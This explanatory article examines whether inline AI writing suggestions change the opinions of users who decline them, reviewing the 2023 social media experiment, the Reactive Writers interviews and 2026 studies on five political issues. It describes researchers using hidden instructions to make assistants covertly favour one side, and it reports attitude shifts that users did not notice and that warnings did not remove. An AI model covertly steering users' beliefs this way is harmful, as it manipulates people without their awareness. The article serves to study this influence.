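# Belief shifts from AI writing suggestions that users saw but never accepted

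## What it means to see a suggestion and not use it

Many AI writing assistants in e-mail programs, word processors and phone keyboards show inline suggestions, which are possible continuations that appear at the cursor, usually in grey, and enter the document only if the writer accepts them. Suppose a woman is writing a short post on whether the death penalty should be illegal. She types "The state should" and stops to think, and grey text finishes the sentence: "not take lives, because courts make mistakes that no appeal can undo." She reads it, then types "keep the death penalty for the worst murders" instead. The suggestion vanishes at her first keystroke. None of it is in her post, and she could truthfully say that she didn't use the assistant. A few recent experiments bear on whether reading the suggestion could still have affected her opinion, as does a much older psychological literature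 on anchors, defaults and resisted persuasion.

### How an inline assistant works

The grey text comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing to predict which words come next. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the version Google built for Gmail. The model predicts a continuation from the words typed so far, the subject line, any earlier message, the date and the user's locale. Each keystroke sends a new request to the server, and nine in ten requests must come back within 60 milliseconds for the feature to feel immediate. The system ranks several possible continuations by probability, adjusted for length, and shows the best one only if its score clears a threshold, so many keystrokes bring up no suggestion.

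The assistants in opinion experiments wait for the writer to pause before offering a suggestion. In the editor that Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 750 milliseconds without typing triggered a request, and the suggestion began to appear about a second and a half after the writer had stopped. It appeared letter by letter and ran to at least two sentences. Participants could accept it one word at a time, with the tab key or a click, or ask for a different one. Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, waited only 300 milliseconds, because even the slow typists in their pilot left shorter gaps than that unless they had paused. They first tried a version in which the tab key inserted the whole phrase, but dropped it when writers complained that they wanted only the first few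 words and had to delete the rest.

Acceptance means inserting some or all of a suggestion with a key press or click. A non-acceptor is a participant who was shown suggestions but inserted no part of any of them. The assistant makes suggestions when the writer pauses. People often pause to work out what to say next, so a suggestion often appears before the writer has settled on her own sentence.

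The writer also does not see all the text the model is continuing. To make an opinionated assistant, whose suggestions favour one side of an issue, Jakesch and colleagues placed a hidden instruction before each participant's draft, asking for an explanation of why social media is good (or bad) for society. Because the model still tended to follow a writer who argued firmly for the other side, they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Participants saw only an ordinary-looking completion. The same researchers point out that an assistant can also lean one way without anyone planning it, because a model may produce some views more often than others.

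### Four ways of not accepting

To turn down a suggestion in Google's office programs, users "keep typing", according to the help page *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*; there is no reject key. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) apply the same rule to GitHub Copilot, which offers programmers lines of code in grey, and count a suggestion as rejected if the programmer goes on typing. They also note that a log of these responses does not show whether the programmer was checking the suggestion, thinking about the code or reading documentation.

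The writer may never have read the suggestion. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) describes a pattern in which the user keeps typing without looking at the list of suggestions, and the list disappears. One film reviewer in the 2022 study by Bhat and colleagues deliberately avoided reading the suggestions because reading them would have broken the flow. Unread grey text can still distract a writer, but she has not taken in its argument.

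Or she may read it without judging it and carry on with the sentence she already had in mind. Something like this is common on phones. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, describe earlier research in which people who used word suggestions checked the list far more often than they picked from it, and sometimes did not pick the right word when it was listed. Unlike a sentence about mistakes by the courts, a single word on a phone keyboard seldom carries an argument.

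Rejecting a suggestion on its merits takes more work, since the writer has to understand the claim and find something wrong with it. A film reviewer rejected a phrase about special effects because the film had none. A participant interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) passed over a claim about social media because they had no personal experience of it. Others wanted to argue back. A writer who argues back has thought harder about the suggestion than many people who accept one, so it would be odd to group her with people who never looked at it.

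Writers may also retype a suggested idea in their own words. Another of the film reviewers had begun a sentence with "The protagonists" when the assistant suggested "were different from each other". The reviewer agreed but wanted to name the characters first, so typed the names and then a longer sentence about how different the two men were. The reviewer said afterwards that, without the suggestion, the sentence would probably have been a general description. Researchers counting key presses would record that idea as declined.

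These categories overlap. One reviewer saw a suggestion praising a film's writing, disagreed, and called the writing "weird", rejecting the opinion but keeping the topic. A person can also fall into several categories. While writing five sentences, they may miss one suggestion, dispute another and borrow from a third. "Non-acceptor" means only that the person never pressed the tab key to accept a suggestion.

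Researchers need other evidence to find out what the writer was thinking. They can track her eyes, interview her over a replay of the session, or test her. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested people who had drafted announcements and similar posts with a chatbot. After finishing the draft, participants answered multiple-choice questions about single pieces of information in it. The study looked at the reverse case, in which information enters a text although the writer never took it in, but the same kind of quiz could in principle show which declined suggestions a writer had read. Mouse and keyboard records are a poor substitute because, as Mei and colleagues say of such traces generally, they are indirect and ambiguous.

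### Text, topics and opinions

An assistant could affect three things here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Studies of writing suggestions can measure three outcomes. The first is which side the text takes. Jakesch and colleagues measured this by having independent readers label every sentence as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. The second is which topics the text covers. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues sorted suggestions and essays into twenty topics, including mental health, to compare the topics the assistant suggested with those people then wrote about. The third is how the writer later answers a survey. An attitude shift is a difference in survey answers that the assistant caused, and this outcome matters most for the question of belief.

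The post on the death penalty shows how a suggestion can affect a writer's text and her opinion differently. Its author defended the penalty, so the text takes the side she would have taken anyway. Suppose that two sentences later she adds, "Courts do make mistakes, but rarely in cases like these." Her post now mentions judicial error, possibly because of the grey sentence, but it still defends the penalty. In the survey she might give the answer she would have given that morning, or a slightly less confident one, and we cannot tell which from her text. Conversely, a writer in a hurry may accept sentences she does not believe, which changes her text without changing her opinion.

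Even a suggestion's effect on a text is hard to judge from the text alone, because people writing about the same topic use many of the same words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, therefore score how closely each answer resembles the AI's suggestion, including answers from people who never saw it. One of their measures divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. If a post contains 60 different words, a suggestion 20, and 8 appear in both, the score is 8/72, or about 0.11. People who saw no suggestion might also score 0.11, so only resemblance beyond this "counterfactual baseline" counts as a sign of influence. Opinions need a baseline too, because people who never saw a suggestion may already agree with it.

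A survey answer is also an indirect measure of belief. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Jakesch and colleagues tried to reduce this by not asking their main attitude question immediately after the writing task.

### Measuring a shift in opinion

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether an assistant changed people's opinions by comparing groups. They randomly assigned participants to write with an assistant that praised social media, with one that criticised it, or with no assistant (the control group). They did not ask for an overall judgment beforehand, because people who have just declared a position may feel bound to stick to it. Random assignment does not make any two participants alike, but in large groups it tends to even out age, politics, stubbornness and prior opinion. A difference in the groups'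 average answers that is too large to attribute to chance is then evidence that the assistant influenced them.

Surveys often record answers on a five-point scale. For the question "Should the death penalty be illegal?", 1 could mean a firm no, 2 leaning no, 3 not sure, 4 leaning yes and 5 a firm yes. Averaging such answers treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which is convenient, but nobody can show that the steps feel equal to the person answering.

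To express the size of a difference, researchers often use the effect size d: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Say the control group averages 2.60 and the group with an assistant arguing for abolition averages 2.85, with a standard deviation of 1.25 in both. Then

d = (2.85 − 2.60) / 1.25 = 0.20.

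The same quarter of a point would give a d of 0.50 if the standard deviation were 0.50, meaning that people had largely agreed to begin with. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though a small average effect on millions of people may matter more than a large one on a few dozen.

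The value of d doesn't show how the shift is divided among individuals. Nobody can move a quarter of a point on a scale of whole numbers. The average in the example would be the same if one participant in four moved up a full point and the rest didn't move, if one in eight moved up two points, or if a larger number moved towards the assistant's view while some, annoyed by it, moved away. So the average can be zero even when people's views changed in both directions.

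### The causal question

The effect of the suggestions on the woman with the death penalty post is A − B, where A is her survey answer after the session and B is the answer she would have given after writing the same post in the same editor without any grey text. Nobody can observe B, since she did see the suggestions. A randomly assigned control group supplies the average of B for everyone the assistant showed suggestions to, but not automatically for those among them who chose to accept none. Comparing those people with the whole control group invites selection bias, an error that comes from comparing people who sorted themselves with people sorted by chance.

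Members of the control group also write a post, so the comparison accounts for any change of mind that comes from the writing itself, but not for the effect of being interrupted. A control group without an assistant encounters neither the distraction of a suggestion nor its argument. Separating the effects of the distraction and the argument would require another group whose assistant offers neutral text.

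The quantity of interest is the exposure effect, the change in opinion caused by seeing suggestions, apart from any change caused by accepting them. For non-acceptors, all of A − B is exposure effect because they accepted nothing. It combines the effects of idle reading, arguing back and restating an idea in one's own words. People who never looked at the screen lower the average. If half the non-acceptors read nothing and were unaffected, an average shift of 0.1 points among all non-acceptors would mean an average shift of 0.2 points among those who did read.

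Switching off a writing assistant stops users from seeing its suggestions, whereas users who decline suggestions one by one have usually been shown each of them already. Declining a suggestion keeps it out of the document but doesn't undo having read it. This difference matters for the opt-out framing, the argument that an assistant is safe because its users may decline what it offers or switch it off. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, suggestions are on by default, and users can turn them off in settings. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* doubted having been influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". That reasoning is sound for the wording of an essay, but it is sound for the writer's opinions only if the exposure effect is close to zero.

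## The 2023 social media experiment and its keystroke logs

In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues published the first experiment to find that an inline assistant can change its users' opinions as well as their wording. Earlier studies had looked at wording. Baumler and Daumé (2026) write in *When Stereotypes GTG* that Kenneth Arnold and colleagues, and later Advait Bhat and colleagues, found that people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text was skewed towards praise and more negative ones when it was skewed towards criticism. In their 2022 study of film reviews, Bhat and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on favourable reviews and another on unfavourable ones, then asked 14 amateur writers to think aloud while using one of the two. The writers worked parts of suggestions into their reviews even when they disagreed with the suggestion as a whole.

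Baumler and Daumé studied single-word suggestions, the kind a phone keyboard offers, in short stories by 414 people. Writers overrode suggestions that went against gender stereotypes, such as a female pronoun for a president, more often than suggestions that fitted them. Most stories were still stereotypical even when every suggestion went against the stereotype. So suggestions can affect a text but still have less influence than what the writer had in mind. The 2023 experiment instead examined what writers believed after they had finished.

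### Two assistants and a control group

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit with a post asking whether social media is good for society, and had to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote without an assistant, 508 wrote with an assistant set up to favour social media, and 491 wrote with one set up to criticise it. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that later systems have since surpassed. The researchers chose a subject on which people had mixed views and were willing to deliberate, and left open whether the results would apply to subjects on which views are entrenched.

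The hidden instructions in each participant's draft mostly kept the model's suggestions in line with the intended view. Independent readers judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported that view and that another 8% were balanced.

The assistants had a marked effect on the posts. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society, compared with 45% in the group with the favourable assistant. Jakesch and colleagues describe people with that assistant as 2.04 times more likely to argue its side, but this figure comes from a logistic regression and fits an odds ratio better than a ratio of percentages. The odds with the assistant (45 to 55) were about 2.1 times the control odds (28 to 72), while the percentage was only 1.6 times as high. The researchers also scored each sentence 1 if it called social media good, −1 if it called it bad and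 0 if it did both or neither. On that scale, the posts in each assistant group differed from the control posts by about 0.29 on average, or half the standard deviation of 0.58 (d = 0.5).

Haste explains some of this difference, which was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. Paid participants in a hurry have a good reason to accept whatever appears. But four minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences, and the slower writers' posts still leaned toward the assistant's view.

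After the writing task came a survey. Its central question, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?", drew these answers:

| Group | No | Undecided | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical assistant | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| No assistant | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Favourable assistant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If a no counts as −1, an undecided answer as 0 and a yes as 1, the control group averages 0.02 and the group with the favourable assistant 0.20. The standard deviation of the answers is about 0.82, so

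d = (0.20 − 0.02) / 0.82 = 0.22,

which is the value Jakesch and colleagues report. For the critical assistant they report a d of 0.19 in the other direction. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance, and both are small by the usual rule of thumb. A gap of 0.18 points would arise if 18 people in a hundred moved one step up the scale, or if nine in a hundred went all the way from no to yes.

The shift in the survey was less than half the size of the shift in the posts, though this comparison is rough because the two scales differ. Many people seem to have written posts that leaned further towards the assistant's side than their own opinions did. The researchers did not repeat the survey question days or weeks later, and they expected the shift to fade. They also noted that they had tested a strongly one-sided assistant in a single short session, whereas people use real assistants for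 months, and those assistants are usually less one-sided.

### The quarter who accepted nothing

The text editor recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could count how much text each person took from the assistant. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant. Another 25% mixed the two, typically when a participant began a sentence and accepted the model's ending. One participant in ten took more than three quarters of their post from the assistant. About a quarter of the 999 people who had an assistant, or roughly 250, accepted no suggestions.

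Jakesch and colleagues give no separate survey result for those 250 people. They put their data and analysis code in a public repository, so an outsider may be able to calculate one if the files link each person's key presses to their answers. The averages in the table above are consistent with a zero, positive or negative effect of exposure on non-acceptors. If the favourable assistant did not shift non-acceptors' views, the remaining three quarters must have shifted by 0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24 points to produce the observed average. If non-acceptors shifted as much as everyone else, both groups shifted by 0.18. If the suggestions irritated non-acceptors so much that they moved 0.10 points the other way, the acceptors must have moved by about 0.27.

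In their 2023 paper, Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways an assistant might change a writer's opinion. It might supply arguments the writer had not thought of. The writer might feel some pressure to go along with it, as with a knowledgeable acquaintance. Or the assistant might change what the writer does, and the writer's opinion might follow. For this last route, Jakesch and colleagues draw on self-perception theory, which holds that people with no firm attitude infer one from their own behaviour. For example, someone who has just posted four sentences praising social media may conclude that they like it.

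That explanation gives little reason to expect a shift in people who accepted no suggestions, since they put none of the assistant's sentences under their own names, unless they rewrote its points in their own words. It does fit people who accepted many suggestions, and the researchers support it by citing the model's strong influence on frequent acceptors. But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because frequent acceptors tended to agree with the assistant already. People whose opinions it contradicted wrote 72% of their sentences unaided, against 59% for people whose opinions it supported. Frequent acceptors would therefore agree with the assistant more in the survey even if nobody had changed their mind. The same self-selection would bias a comparison of non-acceptors with the control group.

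New arguments can have an effect just by being read, so this route matters most for people who decline the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole shift. They reason that if it did, the posts would have moved towards the assistant's side as the arguments accumulated, but they leaned that way from the first sentence to the last. However, this pattern describes the text, and accepted sentences tilt a post from the beginning whether or not they persuade the writer. A writer may also need only one good argument, which could come in the first suggestion. The pattern shows that people weren't persuaded gradually as they wrote, but it doesn't rule out that reading the suggestions changed their opinions.

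Their other reason is that few participants noticed the assistant's bias. When the assistant supported their opinion, 80% agreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" and 10% disagreed. When it contradicted their opinion, 52% still agreed and 30% disagreed. Only 34% of those it supported, and about 20% of those it contradicted, agreed that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. These questions are blunt, since each asks about two things at once, and someone may find a suggestion reasonable without finding it balanced. Still, most people were evidently not on guard against a biased assistant, which also makes it less likely that they shifted their answers to please the researchers. Only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. The published figures do not separate the non-acceptors who noticed the bias from those who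 simply preferred their own phrasing.

### Opinions remembered afterwards

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure participants' overall view of social media before the writing began. Instead, they asked participants at the end whether they had believed, before taking part, that social media was good for society.

Remembered opinions were a flawed substitute because, as the researchers found, the assistant shifted them too, by 14% of their standard deviation. The groups were formed at random, so their true earlier opinions, and any accurate memories of them, should have been about the same. Perhaps people who had come to like social media a little more believed they had always felt that way, or perhaps they wanted to appear consistent. In either case, measuring change by subtracting the remembered opinion from the current one would remove most of the effect. With a shift of about 0.2 standard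 deviations in current opinions and 0.14 in remembered ones, only about 0.06 would be left.

None of this affects the main result, which compares randomly formed groups and needs no earlier measurement. But it makes any finding that depends on who agreed with the assistant at the start less reliable, because the categories "supported" and "contradicted" in the figures above rest on remembered opinions. For example, a participant with no initial view might have written with the favourable assistant, come to approve of social media, and then recalled having approved all along. The researchers would have counted this participant as agreeing with the assistant from the start, and any sentences the participant accepted would have been recorded as accepted by someone who already shared the assistant's view.

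The lack of a true earlier measurement is a more serious problem for non-acceptors. With one, researchers could at least compare a non-acceptor who had disliked social media with control participants who had disliked it equally. The same research group's later experiments surveyed opinions before and after writing, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

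### Writing by reacting

Three of the 2023 researchers, Bhat, Jakesch and Mor Naaman, later studied what happens between when a suggestion appears and when the post is finished. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues recruited 19 new participants in the United States and Britain. Each wrote about social media with a favourable or a critical assistant, then immediately watched a replay of the session with an interviewer for 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer stopped the replay when a suggestion appeared and asked what the participant had been about to write and what the suggestion had made them think.

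In standard theories of composition, a writer reads the question, recalls something relevant and then looks for words to express it. Bhat and colleagues found that the grey suggested text often appeared before people had recalled anything relevant. People then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought about social media. The researchers call this reactive writing and divide it into three stages.

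They call the first one "attention capture." A suggestion appears at the cursor, where the writer is already looking, so she reads it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer who began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Unlike declining a suggestion, this prevented exposure to it. The keystroke logs from 2023 fit this account. Participants with an assistant had suggestions on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds of a session that lasted about 250. Bhat and colleagues then simulated when suggestions would have appeared in the control group's sessions, based on where those writers paused, and got 72 seconds. They attribute the difference, at least 37 seconds, to people reading and weighing suggestions. That extra time would also explain why participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant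 but finished only 7.5% sooner than people who typed everything.

In the second stage, agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep the suggested text. Many participants accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, because they did not disagree with them. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said the assistant had "kinda convinced me that the cons are more". This was the closest any interviewee came to reporting a change of opinion, and this participant had accepted many suggestions, by the end without reading them through.

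In the third stage, post-hoc personalization, the writer adapts the idea. She shortens the sentence, swaps "however" for "but", or adds an example from her own life. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt obliged to explain why they had said it and wrote about their personal experience.

Three participants rejected a suggestion from the assistant and then wrote about its subject. One disliked social media and had been given the assistant favourable to it. The suggestions annoyed this participant and made them want to argue, and what they wrote instead was, in their words, "much more negative". Another disagreed with a suggestion and wrote critically about the same topic, saying "it made me want to push back at it." The third kept thinking about the rejected suggestion and wanted to put their own spin on it.

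These cases show that a declined suggestion can affect what someone writes next, but they are limited evidence about people who accept no suggestions at all. Bhat and colleagues do not identify any interviewee who accepted none. Even the participant most hostile to the favourable assistant accepted a few, out of curiosity about how the tool worked and while already thinking about how to delete them. The two who argued back moved towards the assistant's topics in their writing but opposed its position, and it is unclear from the interviews whether this left them more or less sure of their opinions.

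### Topics in the logs

To see whether the pattern held beyond 19 people, Bhat and colleagues went back to the logs of the 2023 experiment. They dropped malformed and incomplete records and sessions with unusually long or short times, which left 1,291 of the 1,506 participants. This removed 9% of the control group but 17% of the people with an assistant, so the remaining groups may not be quite as comparable as they were after random assignment. A language model then sorted the suggestions and the participants' writing into the twenty topics.

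The key step was to separate text that participants had accepted from text they had typed. The researchers calculated how strongly the topics of the suggestions went together with the topics of the posts, first for all the text and then for the typed part alone:

| Measure | All text | Self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing on a topic after seeing a suggestion on it, relative to seeing none | 3.97 | 1.65 |
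| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion on it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Variation in topic frequency that suggestion frequency accounts for | 85% | 51% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example to illustrate the ratios, that 20% of people who saw no suggestion about addiction wrote about it anyway. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.65 gives 0.41, which corresponds to about 29% of people typing something about addiction themselves. Multiplying by 3.97 gives 0.99, which corresponds to about 50% having some text about it in their posts, whether they typed it or accepted it from the assistant. In the experiment, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's posts, but only 7.5% of what participants typed themselves.

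This study bears on exposure only because it reports separate figures for self-written text, in the right-hand column. These figures are smaller than those for all text but still clearly show a relationship. If suggestions mattered only when people accepted them with the tab key, the figures should be close to odds of 1 and no extra words. The researchers conclude that the suggestions gave people ideas, which they then developed in their own words.

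However, some of the self-written text came from participants who had accepted suggestions. The participant who accepted a sentence about connecting people, for example, then typed dozens of words about personal experience on that topic. An average across all participants combines such cases with those of people who rejected a sentence and argued against it, and the published figures do not show how the 1.95 words divide between the two. The logs record acceptances, so the researchers could have run the same analysis on the quarter of participants who accepted nothing, but they do not report doing so.

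A second difficulty is that the model continued whatever the participant had written, so a topic already in the writer's mind could produce the suggestion instead of the other way round. Someone who types "My nephew is on his phone until three in the morning and" will probably get a suggestion about addiction, but would probably have written about addiction without it. One of the 19 interviewees had been planning to write about finding people with similar interests and, on starting to type, saw the assistant suggest text "along the lines of what I was thinking". The 2023 experiment also shows how much the writer's own words steered the model. When the model composed a full sentence, 86% of its suggestions took the intended side, but when it completed a sentence that the participant had begun, only 62% did, despite two hidden instructions meant to steer it back to that side.

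Even without any such feedback, some topics are simply popular. Imagine two topics and 100 writers whom suggestions do not influence in the slightest. Forty of them will write about mental health and 20 about privacy, whatever the assistant does. Mental health is also a favourite of the model, so 80 writers see a suggestion on it, while only 20 see one on privacy. Counting each writer once for each topic, we have 100 cases in which someone saw a suggestion. In 36 of them (32 for mental health and 4 for privacy) the person wrote on the topic. In the 100 cases without a suggestion, the person wrote on it in 24 (8 and 16). The odds ratio is

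(36 / 64) / (24 / 76) = 1.78,

a little higher than the 1.65 in the real data, although nobody in the example took any notice of the assistant. To rule this out, an analysis has to compare people within the same topic. The formulas that Bhat and colleagues list for their models include no term for how common a topic is. Nor do they include one for the length of the post, although someone who writes more pauses more often, sees more suggestions and types more words on everything.

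The suggestions seem to have influenced which topics participants wrote about. Those given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, and those given the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Participants were assigned an assistant at random, so a common topic or a prior interest cannot easily explain these differences, even allowing for the uneven cut in the sample. But the comparison covers whole posts, including accepted text. The figures for self-written text come from a weaker analysis, because the number of suggestions a person saw on a topic depended partly on that person's own writing. Some interviewees also said that they would not have thought of a topic themselves, and one gave misinformation and hate speech as examples. I trust such reports more for topics than for opinions, since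 the replay let people see what they had been typing when the suggestion appeared.

Records like these allow a sharper test. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *AI-CRP*, released the group's experimental software, which saves and time-stamps every suggestion and user action. A researcher could count only suggestions that raised a topic the writer had not yet mentioned, then check whether the topic appeared in what she typed afterwards. This would exclude cases in which the model was following her text, but not those in which it suggested a point she was already going to make. A better test would randomly choose which topic the assistant suggests at each pause. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is "not strictly causal" and recommend experiments on the process they describe.

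### From topics to beliefs

Even if the 1.65 survived all these tests, it would still describe the topics people wrote about rather than the positions they took. A post saying that social media helps lonely teenagers and one blaming it for their loneliness could fall under the same topic, and the interviewee who wrote against a suggestion would be counted as having taken up its topic. Both assistants often suggested friends and family, one presumably as something social media strengthens and the other as something it damages. The analysis also left out the sentences closest to an overall opinion. A statement such as "social media is good for society" fits none of the twenty topics, and Bhat and colleagues removed everything uncategorised before running their models. They did not analyse the survey answers.

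Bhat and colleagues offer a reason to think that the topics of suggestions could influence beliefs. Media researchers have long held that newspapers and broadcasters have more influence over which issues people think about than over what they conclude. An assistant that keeps mentioning addiction may similarly leave a writer thinking about addiction when she weighs up social media a few minutes later. Bhat and colleagues also cite research on self-persuasion, which has found that arguments people produce or elaborate themselves can influence them more than arguments from others. That would help explain why a person who accepts a suggestion and then illustrates it from her own life might end up believing it. If she argues against the suggestion instead, the same mechanism should move her away from the assistant's view, because the arguments she produces are her own objections. If both effects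 occur, people who decline suggestions may shift in opposite directions, and their average shift could be small even though they thought about the suggestions a good deal.

*Reactive Writers* bases its design proposals on the first stage of its account, in which the writer reads the suggestion before she has decided anything. Bhat and colleagues would show inline text only when the writer's direction is already clear, to help her finish a thought she already has. Suggestions that might change the topic or the stance would appear less often and away from the cursor, for example in a sidebar that she can consult when she wants ideas. The researchers would also show several alternatives instead of one polished sentence, with some indication of how each would alter the surrounding text. They have not tested any of these designs. A sidebar would at least let a writer decide whether to look at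 a suggestion before deciding whether to use it. Showing several alternatives at the cursor might make the choice more visible, but a writer who wanted none of them would have more to read before rejecting them.

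## The 2026 experiments on five political issues

After the social media experiment, the same research group studied issues that divide American voters. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote about standardised testing in education, the death penalty, voting rights for felons (people convicted of serious crimes), genetically modified organisms (GMOs) or fracking (fracturing rock to extract oil and gas). The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

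Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead author, told Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that older psychological research had found that changing what people write can change what they think. The team suspected that biased suggestions would work the same way, so they were looking mainly for changes in belief caused by what people wrote. Their finding about people who accepted no suggestions seems to have been a by-product.

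### Standardised testing

All 1,485 participants in the testing experiment wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. A control group wrote without help. Another group wrote with an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that the researchers had set up to favour the tests. Its suggestions were about 24 words long, and participants could accept them by pressing the tab key. The remaining participants, in the static-text condition, read a fixed list of AI-generated arguments for testing and then wrote without an assistant. The researchers included this group to check whether the arguments alone could explain any change of opinion.

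Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the study's purpose harder to guess. On a five-point scale, people who had written with the assistant were on average nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. People who had read the list shifted less.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* also reports a shift of almost half a point on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Half a point is an eighth of the scale's length, and would be the average shift if half the participants moved one step and the rest did not move. That is a lot for one short essay. It is also somewhat more than in 2023, when the favourable assistant shifted answers by about 9% of the scale's length, but the subjects, models and questions were all different. The effect size d could be small or medium, depending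 on how widely answers varied.

### Four more issues, with opinions measured first

In the other experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,097 people to write about the death penalty, felon voting, GMOs or fracking, and used GPT-4, a more advanced model. According to Neuroscience News, the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and GMOs and conservative on felon voting and fracking. A general drift to the left or right therefore could not have moved people towards the assistant's position on all four issues.

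In an example from Science News, a participant answering the question "Should the death penalty be illegal?" typed "In my view". The assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who declined the suggestion would probably still have read both the position and the legal argument for it.

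The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person's answer moved. The 2023 experiment could not measure this because it collected no overall views of social media beforehand. The gap also makes people less likely to repeat their earlier answer just to be consistent. Dolan reports that participants with an assistant moved from their original positions towards its side, while the control group did not move. The control group is still necessary because people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, and a news story in between could have changed everyone's mind. Dolan describes no such earlier survey for the testing experiment, so the evidence there is a comparison between groups, as in 2023.

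An even split of the sample across the four issues would put about 270 people on each, some in the control group and others with an assistant, with or without a warning about its bias. Mor Naaman, the senior author, says the assistants shifted attitudes across different topics and political leanings. Pooling the four issues gives a reasonable basis for estimating an average effect, but the group who accepted no suggestions must have been small on any one issue.

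### Unnoticed bias and unsuccessful warnings

About three quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Dolan adds that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that most were unaware of the bias and its influence on them.

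The evidence is better for the bias than for the influence, because some of the people who denied being influenced may have been right. The average shift could have come from about half the participants moving one step and the other half not moving at all. It is hard to tell who was influenced, because one person's answer may change by a step for unrelated reasons. The experiment therefore does not establish that most people changed their minds without noticing.

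In the four-issue experiment, the researchers told some participants that the assistant was biased before they started writing, and told others immediately after they finished. They expected these warnings to reduce the shift in participants' views, because similar messages had worked against misinformation. Neither warning did, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Naaman's statement that "nothing helped".

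The paper is a little more guarded, saying that the messages "failed to significantly reduce the attitude shift" (quoted in *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, a post on the design blog Unsung). Any difference between people who got a message and people who didn't was small enough to be due to chance. With a few hundred people in a group, the experiments could easily have missed the effect of a warning that removed a fifth of the shift, but they should have detected the effect of one that eliminated it. The result is therefore good evidence that such warnings don't eliminate the shift, but weaker evidence that they have no effect.

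The warnings were also quite mild. The researchers modelled them on the short, general notices in commercial products, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box about checking important information. Someone who knows an assistant is biased still has to decide, while writing, whether its point about the Eighth Amendment is good. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better next to the biased suggestion.

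The failure of the warnings does not show whether seeing the suggestions was enough to change opinions. An argument can persuade a reader who knows its source is biased, but warned participants may just as well have kept accepting suggestions and been influenced by the text this added to their essays. Comparing how many suggestions each group accepted would help. If warned participants accepted far fewer but their opinions shifted just as much, exposure would look more important. If they accepted as many as everyone else, the warning did not change the behaviour that might have caused the shift.

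### "Even among" and "even including"

These experiments are the main source for the claim that a suggestion can change the opinion of someone who doesn't accept it. According to Dolan, the shift in the testing experiment "occurred even among the roughly thirty percent" of participants who accepted no suggested words. Read literally, this statement means that someone analyzed those participants' answers separately and found a shift.

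In the same article, Williams-Ceci says that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". Read literally, this means that the average attitude shifted among everyone who had an assistant, a group that included participants who did not accept the suggestions.

A shift that holds "even including" people who accepted no suggestions is an average over everyone with an assistant. That average could have moved by half a point because the 70% who accepted something moved further than that, just as a company's average pay can rise by 5% while some staff have their pay frozen. The non-acceptors could have moved towards the assistant, stayed put or moved slightly away from it. Only a shift "even among" the non-acceptors would be an estimate for that group.

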